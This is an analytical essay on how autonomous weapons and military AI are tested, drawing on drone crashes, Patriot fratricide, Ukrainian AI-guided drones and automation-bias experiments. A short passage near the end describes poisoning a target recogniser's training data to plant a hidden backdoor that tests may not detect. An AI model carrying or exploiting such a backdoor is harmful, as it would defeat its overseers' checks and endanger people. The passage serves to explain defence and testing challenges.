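The CCA firings tested the launch but not the choice of target. A few years earlier, an Air Force Research Laboratory programme called Golden Horde had tested mainly the choice of target. Its engineers fitted small glide bombs with radios and a seeker that could detect satellite-navigation jammers. After release, the bombs could share what they detected and divide the targets among themselves, but only within rules that planners had loaded before the flight.

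In December 2020 an F-16 dropped two of these bombs. According to the laboratory, they detected a jammer but, following their rules, selected two higher-priority targets instead. An improper software load kept the new targets from reaching the bombs' navigation systems, so both hit a fail-safe location that planners had set in advance.

Detection and target choice apparently worked, but guidance failed because it never received the result of the choice. The developers could have run the cooperation program in many simulated attacks without finding this fault, because the program worked correctly and the problem was in the software installed on the two bombs. A ground test of those bombs with their final software loaded would have been much more likely to find it. The fail-safe worked as intended, and the bombs landed in a harmless place chosen in advance in case they failed.

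The laboratory dropped four bombs in February 2021 and six that May, and reported that in these tests the bombs cooperated in flight. Golden Horde then moved towards a simulated arena called Colosseum, where developers can test digital models of cooperating weapons. Simulation is useful for comparing tactics because engineers can reuse a simulated bomb as often as they need. But it would probably miss the best-known failure of the live trials, in which the bombs had the wrong software, because a digital model normally comes with the right software.

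### What one firing can establish

By the formula for clean records, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. This is too pessimistic for integration, because many integration faults happen every time. If a connector has two wires swapped, or the aircraft sends a height in feet to a missile programmed for metres, every launch goes wrong. One successful shot therefore rules out every fault of this kind that would have spoiled it, but only for that aircraft, software version and set of conditions. That is enough to justify the Air Force's claim to have passed a milestone.

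A single shot is unlikely to reveal an intermittent fault. A timing error that stops one launch in 50, for example, has a 98% chance of going undetected. The YFQ-42A's shot hardly counts as a second trial, because the airframe and release method were different, and the mission software probably was too.

The firings did not test how well the mission software chooses targets. Suppose one version of the software always picks the hostile aircraft out of ten tracks, and another picks at random. If testers give each version a single track and a human order to attack it, as they did in July, both will fire at the same target. Because the result is equally likely with either version, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the firing doesn't change the odds that the software chooses well.

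Even a hundred clean launches at single, preselected targets would only lower the upper bound on the launch failure rate to about 3%. They would not show what the software does when it encounters two aircraft and only one is an enemy. To find that out, testers have to present the software with things it should not attack. This doesn't require a missile, but it is difficult for other reasons.

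## Accidents and combat use

Test planners choose the conditions of a test, but accidents are unplanned, and in combat the enemy chooses many of the conditions. Reports of accidents and battles can therefore reveal failures that every earlier stage missed. They seldom show how common those failures are, because estimating a rate also requires the number of flights on which the same failure could have occurred, which companies and armed forces rarely publish. Some failures are also easier to hide than a crash. If a jet turns the wrong way and recovers, the error may appear only in an engineer's log.

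### The loss of a YFQ-42A

A YFQ-42A crashed at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. In General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), a spokesman said that nobody was hurt and that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". He didn't name the safeguards, but since the aircraft was lost, he presumably meant those that protect people.

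General Atomics and the Air Force investigated the mishap together. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, technical authorities approved the change, and flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

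The investigators attributed the crash to the autopilot, not to a learned tactical agent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy software, so even an agent with perfect tactics would have lost the aircraft.

#### How a wrong centre of gravity can cause a crash

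In an interview with Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president, David Alexander, said that the fault was in a new autopilot for hard manoeuvring. Trimble calls it a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. Autopilots of this type contain a model of the aircraft and work backwards from the motion they should produce to the control movement that will produce it. In simplified form, the nose rotates up or down with acceleration

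a = (M + Kδ)/I

where M is the turning force of the air on the aircraft with the controls centred, δ (delta) is the angle of the control surface, K is the turning force that each degree of it adds, and I is the aircraft's resistance to rotation. To get a chosen acceleration, the autopilot sets

δ = (Ia − M)/K

M depends on the centre of gravity, because the aircraft rotates around that point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wings produce 40,000 newtons of lift and the real centre of gravity is 10 centimetres behind the position the autopilot has calculated. The autopilot's value for M is then wrong by 4,000 newton-metres. If I is 15,000 kilogram square metres, the nose will accelerate upwards at about 15 degrees per second squared when the autopilot has predicted no rotation. A real autopilot also measures the aircraft's motion and corrects for part of such an error, but just after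 take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

#### Could a ground test have found it?

The answer depends on where the wrong figure came from, which neither the company nor the Air Force has explained. If engineers entered a wrong value in a table that the simulator also used, the simulated aircraft would have matched the autopilot's figure and flown normally. If the program miscalculated from correct fuel readings, a ground rig that ran through many fuel loads would probably have exposed the error. A rig with simulated sensors would probably have missed a faulty fuel gauge. In some of these cases, the engineers could have found the error by weighing the loaded aircraft and comparing the result with the autopilot's figure.

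The YFQ-42A had been flying since August 2025, so the error presumably depended on something that had changed, such as the software version, the fuel load or the equipment aboard. The change also remains unexplained. Earlier flights of mission software on the MQ-20 stand-in would probably not have exposed the error, because General Atomics developed the new autopilot for the YFQ-42A.

The crash shows that the ground tests missed at least one serious fault. But the tests were not necessarily poor, since they may have caught many others that nobody announced.

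Alexander also told Trimble that the company's standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties, while the new one had "like 43 flights". If the crash was one of those 43, the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from about 0.06% to 12% of flights. The 700,000 sorties do little to narrow that interval, because they were flown with different software on aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard. The flight count starts again from zero for the repaired version that flew in May.

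#### Test risk and operational risk

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He reasons that losing an uncrewed aircraft in a test is better than discovering the same fault in a war. The programme could also continue despite the loss. In the week of the crash, airmen from the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew several sorties with the rival YFQ-44A.

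This trade is sensible for faults that testing reveals. A fault that destroys the aircraft on one flight in 40 has a 66% chance of appearing within 43 flights, but one that does so on one flight in 1,000 has a 4% chance. A short, fast test programme therefore removes mainly the frequent faults and leaves many of the rare ones to appear in squadron service. The Air Force ordered the aircraft into production within weeks of its return to flight, so it accepted both test risk and operational risk for the rare faults. A single crash and a quick repair also can't validate the approach, because there was no slower programme to compare it with.

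### Drone boats off California

Reuters reporter Jeans obtained videos of a July 2025 US Navy test in which an autonomous boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the first on its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea each built one of the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact.

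Weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water. Four people familiar with the matter described the accident to Jeans.

The causes of the accidents are less certain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomous software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. After the accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomous software, according to two other people. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety.

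If that account is right, the accidents came from the kind of interface fault that a hardware rig should be good at finding. But a rig finds faults only in situations that someone thinks to set up. The collision required one boat to fail in another's path, a situation that tests of a single boat in open water would never have created. The capsizing happened under tow, when the vessel should not have been driving itself. Engineers who test patrols and attacks may give little thought to what the software does while someone is moving the boat between tests.

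In April, a few months before the collision, the Navy's drone-boat procurement unit had announced a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels, calling it "a major step forward". The accidents are consistent with that result, since software can work well in a planned mission and fail when a neighbouring boat stops. The public reports don't give the number of test runs, so they can't show whether these boats were unusually accident-prone or the press had covered two isolated accidents.

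### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which combines radar, computers and interceptor missiles, shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These cases are much better documented than the recent ones because official inquiries published their findings. Patriot's software classified targets using programmed criteria rather than machine learning, but the cases show how a weapon can do its main job well and still fail badly in surroundings its design did not suit.

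Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and its batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three people. In a third incident, an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

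#### Thousands of friends for every enemy

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. By the formula for clean records, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake to show that the rate was lower than this. Yet the two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements, because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. When real targets are this rare, mistakes can account for a large share of all shots even if the error rate per friendly flight is very low.

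The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating methods, displays and software were "a poor match" for these conditions. The system worked largely automatically, and its crews learned to trust it, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack, when any delay could be fatal. A test with many incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft would have favoured the same design.

#### How a Tornado became a missile

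The Tornado, ZG710, was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have.

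The battery sent an electronic identification request, and the Tornado did not respond. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what appeared to be a missile heading straight for them. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat, not on spotting false alarms.

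Several protections failed together. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and poor information about the aircraft around them. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The British investigators thought the missing communications might partly explain the missing codes. Multiplying failure probabilities understates the risk when failures share a cause. Two protections that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if they are independent, but can fail together as often as one time in 100 if the same missing equipment disables both.

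The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the encrypted request, had passed a ground check before the engines started. The investigators found no firm evidence that it worked at any point in the mission, and thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a check by radio after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

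US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Ministry of Defence listed eight contributory factors, with the classification criteria first. Both accounts can be true, since a working transponder would have prevented the shot and narrower criteria probably would have too. But an air force that acted only on the American finding would repair transponders and leave the criteria unchanged.

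Training exercises had exposed part of the problem before the accident. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many of them, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Exposing the fault didn't protect anyone because it was left in place.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves in Ukraine

The largest body of recent combat experience with learned software aboard weapons comes from Ukraine. Much of it concerns first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the radio link just as the drone nears its target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by a Washington research institute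 based on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers.

One answer to jamming is the TFL-1, a $50 to $100 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, made up of a camera and a small computer. The pilot flies within about 500 metres of a target, selects it on the screen and flips a switch. One program then tracks the target in the image while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The drone can therefore lock on from outside a 300-metre jamming zone and continue without a radio link. The pilot can correct the aim until the link fails, but can't call off the attack after that.

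This task is much narrower than a dogfight. A person picks the target, and the machine handles the last stretch. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls it "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Russia is building similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers announced serial production of one, the Tyuvik, in May 2025.

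#### Retraining from the battlefield

CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers train small neural networks on small sets of images from their own combat operations, social media or the defence ministry's archive. They retrain often because both sides keep changing their decoys and camouflage. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes one of The Fourth Law's daily field tests, held near Kyiv. An employee drove a car along a dirt road, and the pilot locked the drone onto it and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, then flew itself to the car. Such a test can quickly show whether a new version still tracks a moving vehicle, but it is a much poorer guide to how the drone will cope with smoke, a camouflage net or a decoy.

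Combat also exposes equipment designed for the conditions of earlier wars. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when Iraq and Afghanistan had little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies and struggled against Russian jammers in 2022. Skydio's staff told CSIS that they visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years while developing a replacement.

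Shield AI tried a more staged approach with its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in 2024. The drone first flew at a test range against seven jammers operating at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres, where it found a battery of Buk anti-aircraft missiles and sent back coordinates for a successful rocket strike. The mission relied on the part of the drone's Hivemind software that estimates position without satellite navigation, and it is good evidence that this function can work in combat.

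#### What the claimed hit rates measure

Published hit rates for drones with terminal guidance, the software that steers the last part of the flight, vary widely. Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), a Ukrainian account of a Le Monde report, gives two small counts for the TFL-1. 24 Канал's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи* gives the developers' own claim but notes that they have not published a test method.

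| Claim | Who made it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| All of the first 10 test launches hit | A Ukrainian unit, in Інше ТВ | Range, type of target, strength of jamming |
| About half of 20 launches succeeded | A pilot in the 412th Nemesis brigade, in Інше ТВ | What counted as success |
| Success rose from 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews | Number of launches, which units |
| Missions are 2–4 times more successful | The developers, in 24 Канал | Test method, number of launches |

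The two counts can at least be compared, because they include totals. Ten hits in ten launches are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and ten in twenty with a success rate from 27% to 73%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because if both units had the same odds of success, the brigade would have had all ten failures only about 0.6% of the time. The brigade may have faced harder targets or heavier jamming, had less practice, or defined success more strictly.

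Estimates of the improvement also depend on the success rate of ordinary drones. Operators told CSIS that most missions without such guidance succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that manually flown drones in general succeed 30 to 50% of the time. A rise to 70–80% multiplies the success rate by 3.5 to 8 if it starts at 10–20%, but by only 1.4 to 2.7 if it starts at 30–50%.

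The missing denominator also makes success rates easy to misread. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones. Jamming or breakdowns stop 30 on the way, 20 find no target, and 50 lock on, of which 40 hit. The unit can truthfully report a success rate of 80% per lock or 40% per launch. If ordinary drones hit in 15% of launches, guidance has made each launch about 2.7 times as effective, but someone who compares 80% with 15% will think the improvement is more than fivefold.

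"Hit" is also a loose term. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", so a drone may hit a tank without hitting the part that would destroy it. None of the claims in the table includes a count of attacks on the wrong object. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make an error that endangers friendly troops or civilians, and a hit rate for intended targets would not measure that danger.

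#### Missing outcomes and a changing enemy

Units often cannot observe the attacks from which they would learn most about terminal guidance. A drone that loses its radio link also stops sending video, so its unit may not know whether it hit its target unless another drone is watching. Suppose that 100 drones lock on and half lose their link. If 40 of the 50 visible attacks succeed, the unit may report a success rate of 80%. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on the 50 unseen attacks, which took place in the conditions terminal guidance is meant for.

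Units also choose which attacks to publish, and they have little reason to release videos of drones that miss. Manufacturers have a reason to favor successes too, because they want larger government orders. Videos and counts from both can still prove that a drone sometimes hits a moving vehicle without a pilot, but not how often.

The enemy also changes the conditions. If Russian units extended their jamming from 300 metres to a kilometre, a module that locks on at 500 metres would lose much of its advantage. 24 Канал reports that the developers now claim lock-on at up to a kilometre, but at that distance a target looks half as wide as it does at 500 metres and has twice as long to move behind cover. A hit rate measured before such a change would no longer apply, and it also has to be measured again after the neural network is retrained.

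A brigade could still get much better figures from its own launches. It could log every drone's software version before take-off, have a second drone watch each attack, and choose at random which drones carry the module. Random selection would sometimes require it to send an ordinary drone when it had a better one ready, and a brigade under attack has good reason to refuse that.

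## Choosing targets and supervising the machine

In 2003, a Patriot battery accurately tracked and shot down a British Tornado that it had mistaken for a missile. Staged testing can greatly improve tracking and accuracy, because engineers can measure both, but it is much less effective at improving the decision whether to attack at all.

### Why judgement is harder to simulate than flight

Engineers can measure the error in a flight model. The Delft team, for example, found from flight data that its interceptor model predicted lift much more accurately than sideways force. A simulated decision to attack can be scored this way only if someone already knows the right answer.

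Whether a target is real or a decoy has a right answer, and someone can often find it later by photographing the wreckage. But an enemy has good reason to hide its newest decoys until it needs them, so testers may have no pictures of them until the weapon is already in combat.

Surrender is harder to recognise. The laws of war protect anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, but a soldier lying down beside his rifle may be giving up or taking cover. Engineers have few sensor recordings of real surrenders, and if they film actors instead, the recordings show only the gestures the engineers asked for. Simulators have a similar problem. If programmers make simulated civilians always run from the sound of an aircraft, an agent trained with them can learn that people who stay put are fighters. It will score well in every later test in that simulator, even though the people who stay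 put in a real town include the wounded and the old.

There may be no agreed answer for civilian harm. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates, but harm and advantage have no common unit. The outcome doesn't settle the question either. Legality depends on what the commander could reasonably have expected beforehand, so an attack that happens to kill no civilians may still have been unlawful.

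Testers could ask ten military lawyers to label 1,000 invented cases and then train a program on the majority answers. The program's score would measure how well it imitated those ten lawyers. Lawyers from another country might label some cases differently, since states disagree about what limits existing law sets for autonomous weapons, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the UN Secretary-General.

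Many programmes avoid this problem by leaving the judgement to a person. DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* describes how a human may choose the targets and weapons while the software handles the manoeuvres. But that person often has to rely on a machine for information about the target.

### A good recogniser with mostly false alarms

Suppose a program searches sensor images for mobile missile launchers. It raises an alarm for 95% of launchers and for 2% of other vehicles. Testers try it on 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, and it gives the right answer 96.5% of the time. Only 10 of its 485 alarms are false.

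An aircraft then uses the program over a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The program finds 19 of them, but it also raises about 200 false alarms, because 2% of the other 9,980 vehicles set it off. The software hasn't changed, yet 91% of its alarms are now false. In general,

false share of alarms = f(1 − q) / [f(1 − q) + dq]

where q is the share of vehicles that are launchers, d is the share of launchers the program detects, and f is the share of other vehicles that trigger it.

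| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 91% |
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 99% |

The false-alarm rate also depends on which other vehicles are present. Suppose the program mistakes 21% of fuel tankers for launchers, because they look similar, but only 1% of the other vehicles that aren't launchers. If tankers made up 5% of the non-launchers in the test, these rates average out to the program's 2%. Near a refinery, where tankers make up 40% of the non-launchers, the average rises to 9%. With 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the program would then raise about 900 false alarms, and 98% of all its alarms would be false.

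Engineers can make the program stricter, though it will then usually miss more launchers. For half of its alarms in the original region to be real, the program could flag no more than about 0.19% of other vehicles. By the formula for clean records, engineers would have to test it on about 1,600 of these vehicles without a false alarm to show that the rate is this low. That many photographs are easy to collect, but they would have to resemble the traffic in the next war.

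An operator can also check each alarm. An operator who gets 219 alarms in an eight-hour shift has about two minutes for each. If the operator approves every real target and rejects nine out of ten false alarms, the force will attack 19 launchers and 20 other vehicles. The safety of the whole system therefore depends heavily on how well the operator rejects false alarms, which testers can measure only by testing people.

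### How people treat a machine's advice

People can rely on such advice more than the machine's accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject it despite evidence that it is good (algorithm aversion).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with ten seconds for each, or seven in some rounds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

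Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate of changing answers was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge corrects this.

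The evidence for the fall among the highest scorers is thin, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a sign of bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow a supposedly well-tested adviser. Yet describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points, so most participants paid little attention to its testing, which should have mattered most.

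Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These rates appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

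The cadets also responded more to the description of the adviser, switching nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take the results as initial evidence that training can reduce automation bias, but acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

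The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the civilians in 45.1%. But the cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds they played with AI advice. It therefore probably includes rounds in which a cadet was already right, the AI agreed, and the cadet had no reason to switch. If the researchers counted these as rejections, the true rate of aversion was much lower.

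Distrusting a machine can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. A safety campaign that only taught crews to distrust machines could make such mistakes more likely.

### Measuring pilots' trust in the air

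The ACE programme, which flew agents on the X-62A, also tried to measure pilots' trust during flight. DARPA reports that test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jets at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. The programme then ran a trust experiment in simulators in January 2023 and planned further flights on the X-62A.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes live-flight research from the same university. The experiment covered nine scenarios and nine pilots, who each had to manage a mission while monitoring an agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent and how hard they were working. They also recorded how much the pilots looked away from their task to check on the agent, and a pilot who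 rarely checks presumably trusts it.

These measures can show how much a pilot trusts an agent but not whether the agent deserves it. If one pilot checks the agent every two seconds and another every ten, the second is using the time better when trouble takes 30 seconds to develop, but is in danger when the agent can start an unrecoverable dive in five. Highland and colleagues left it to later work to classify the trust they had measured as appropriate, too high or too low.

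*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, on a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the agent and other tasks. With the system on, the pilots trusted the agent more, did their other tasks better and had less mental workload. However, the agents were only "simulated to be in control" during the live manoeuvres, and greater trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before.

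ACE's experiments concerned trust in an agent's manoeuvring. A pilot can often see or feel a bad turn, but may have no independent way to check whether a distant radar track is labelled correctly.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, come closer to this problem. They work for CAE, a company that sells military training systems. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four CCAs from an F-16 simulator on missions against enemy air defences. Each mission had five tracks, some of them decoys. A tablet showed a confidence score, based on the CCAs' combined sensor data, that each track was a real target. Participants were supposed to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. Some scores were wrong, but participants could check them against each aircraft's own sensor data. In two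 of the four missions, they also had to avoid fishing boats that turned hostile.

Participants rated their trust from one to five throughout each mission, and Scielzo and Lin found these ratings a useful guide to how participants treated the recommendations. But after participants attacked a target or dismissed a decoy, the tablet showed them whether they had been right. They could learn within minutes that the scores were unreliable, whereas a pilot in combat might not find out for days, if ever.

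In another simulator study, reported in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, 13 fighter pilots each monitored four CCAs in six scenarios. One aircraft was unreliable in four of the scenarios, so each pilot saw a faulty aircraft in 4 of 24 cases. Researchers need frequent faults to collect enough data in an afternoon. Operational aircraft should fail much less often, and rare failures are probably harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Supervisors may therefore pay less attention to an agent if its error rate falls from one in six to one in 1,000.

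Trust also changes with experience. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights from 2021 to 2023 in an aircraft that could fly with or without a pilot. They argue that standard models treat trust as too static. If they are right, a single measurement of a crew's trust, taken just before a system enters service, could be misleading a year later.

### When the operator knows the missile is inert

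The operator in the YFQ-44A's first missile shot knew that the missile was inert and the target imaginary. No experiment described here made operators fear, as they would in war, that a mistaken order could destroy an airliner full of people or that a refusal could let an enemy kill friends.

This could bias the results in either direction. Someone who knows that nobody can die may approve an attack too easily. But participants also know that researchers are watching and probably expect some of the advice to be wrong, so they may check it more carefully than they would in the tenth hour of a real shift. These effects could cancel out or leave a large error.

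Testers can remove some of the difference. They could slip false targets into routine exercises without warning, and rarely enough that crews don't expect them. Airport security already does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Over a year, such a scheme could show how often tired crews approve a bad target. It could not reproduce the fear of being killed, which matters most for an operator near the fighting. An operator directing CCAs from a distant base is probably easier to test realistically than an F-22 pilot under attack.

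### Deception and jamming

An enemy can spoil a recogniser's results by changing what its sensors detect. Suppose that in the earlier region the enemy replaces 100 ordinary vehicles with inflatable launchers. If the program flags 80 of them as launchers and the operator rejects half of those, the force will attack 19 launchers, 40 decoys and about 20 ordinary vehicles. Fewer than a quarter of its weapons now hit launchers. The decoys mostly waste weapons, but they also take up time the operator needs to spot the ordinary vehicles, some of which may have people in them.

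Attacks on the program itself can be harder to notice. A saboteur might add pictures of launchers with a particular painted stripe to the training data and label them "truck". The finished program would recognise every launcher in the test set but miss any with the stripe. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study that the Air Force requested, warns that the best available tests may be unable to detect such backdoors before something triggers them.

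The study found that most published research on such attacks assumes the attacker has free access to the program, which is unlikely with the protections on fielded Air Force systems. But it also found that defences designed for known attacks don't work against new ones, that making a program harder to fool seems to reduce its ordinary performance, and that researchers don't yet understand how attacks affect people and AI working together. A program that passes every known attack in a test may therefore perform worse on real targets and still be vulnerable to new attacks.

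Jamming can remove the human from the decision or leave the human with old information. If an operator approves an attack on a lorry from an image that is 20 seconds old, and the lorry is moving at 15 metres per second, it is already 300 metres from where the image shows it. A bus may now be beside it. An aircraft that carries on with the attack when its link is jammed may be acting on an outdated judgement, but if it always abandons the attack, the enemy can protect a target just by jamming the link. Testers can measure how often the link fails, but the commander has to choose between these risks.

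### Many agents at once

Testing one agent thoroughly doesn't show what several will do together. Suppose three aircraft each misidentify 5% of objects and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if all three run the same software and see the same decoy from similar angles, they may make the same mistake, and the majority's error rate would stay close to 5%. Testing one aircraft would measure the 5% error rate, but not how closely the three aircraft's errors are linked.

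Sharing data can also create false confidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an object is a launcher, and one aircraft's sensor then gives a reading that is nine times as likely from a launcher as from anything else. The chance rises to 50%. The aircraft sends its report to a second one, which passes it on to a third. If the third aircraft treats both copies as new evidence, it will calculate

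odds = (1/9) × 9 × 9 = 9

which is a 90% chance. The operator in Scielzo and Lin's experiment would have had to treat this as a recommendation to attack, although only one sensor had seen anything. Engineers know this problem and can label each report with its source, but they have to check that every aircraft in the group reads the labels in the same way.

Unintended interactions between the two sides' agents are even harder to test. If both sides' agents turn towards any aircraft that approaches, a patrol could escalate into a fight within seconds, even if each program is designed to act cautiously. Neither side can test this in advance because neither has the other's software. The National Academies also found in 2023 that the Air Force had no service-wide policies or infrastructure for testing autonomous systems, individually or as parts of larger groups.

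### Can anyone test these systems adequately?

The National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard process for testing AI and no standard measures of how well people and machines work together. Each project had improvised its own test methods. The committee concluded that the Air Force could not yet successfully adopt AI, but thought it could fix much of this. It noted that the engineering principles behind earlier weapons still apply, and recommended a senior official with real authority over AI testing, teams that attack the Air Force's own systems, and continued monitoring after systems enter service.

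The study describes 2023, and defence officials have since issued guidance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It recommends involving testers from the start of development, checking whether operators trust a system as much as its performance warrants, and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what software can do. But this first edition leaves it to later editions to cover reinforcement learning, the method behind the dogfighting agents, more fully.

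Formal methods are also much more useful for flight than for target choice. Engineers can state "never leave this area" as a condition on the aircraft's coordinates and perhaps prove that the software satisfies it. They can't do the same for "never attack a civilian vehicle", because nobody can define a civilian vehicle in terms of pixels.

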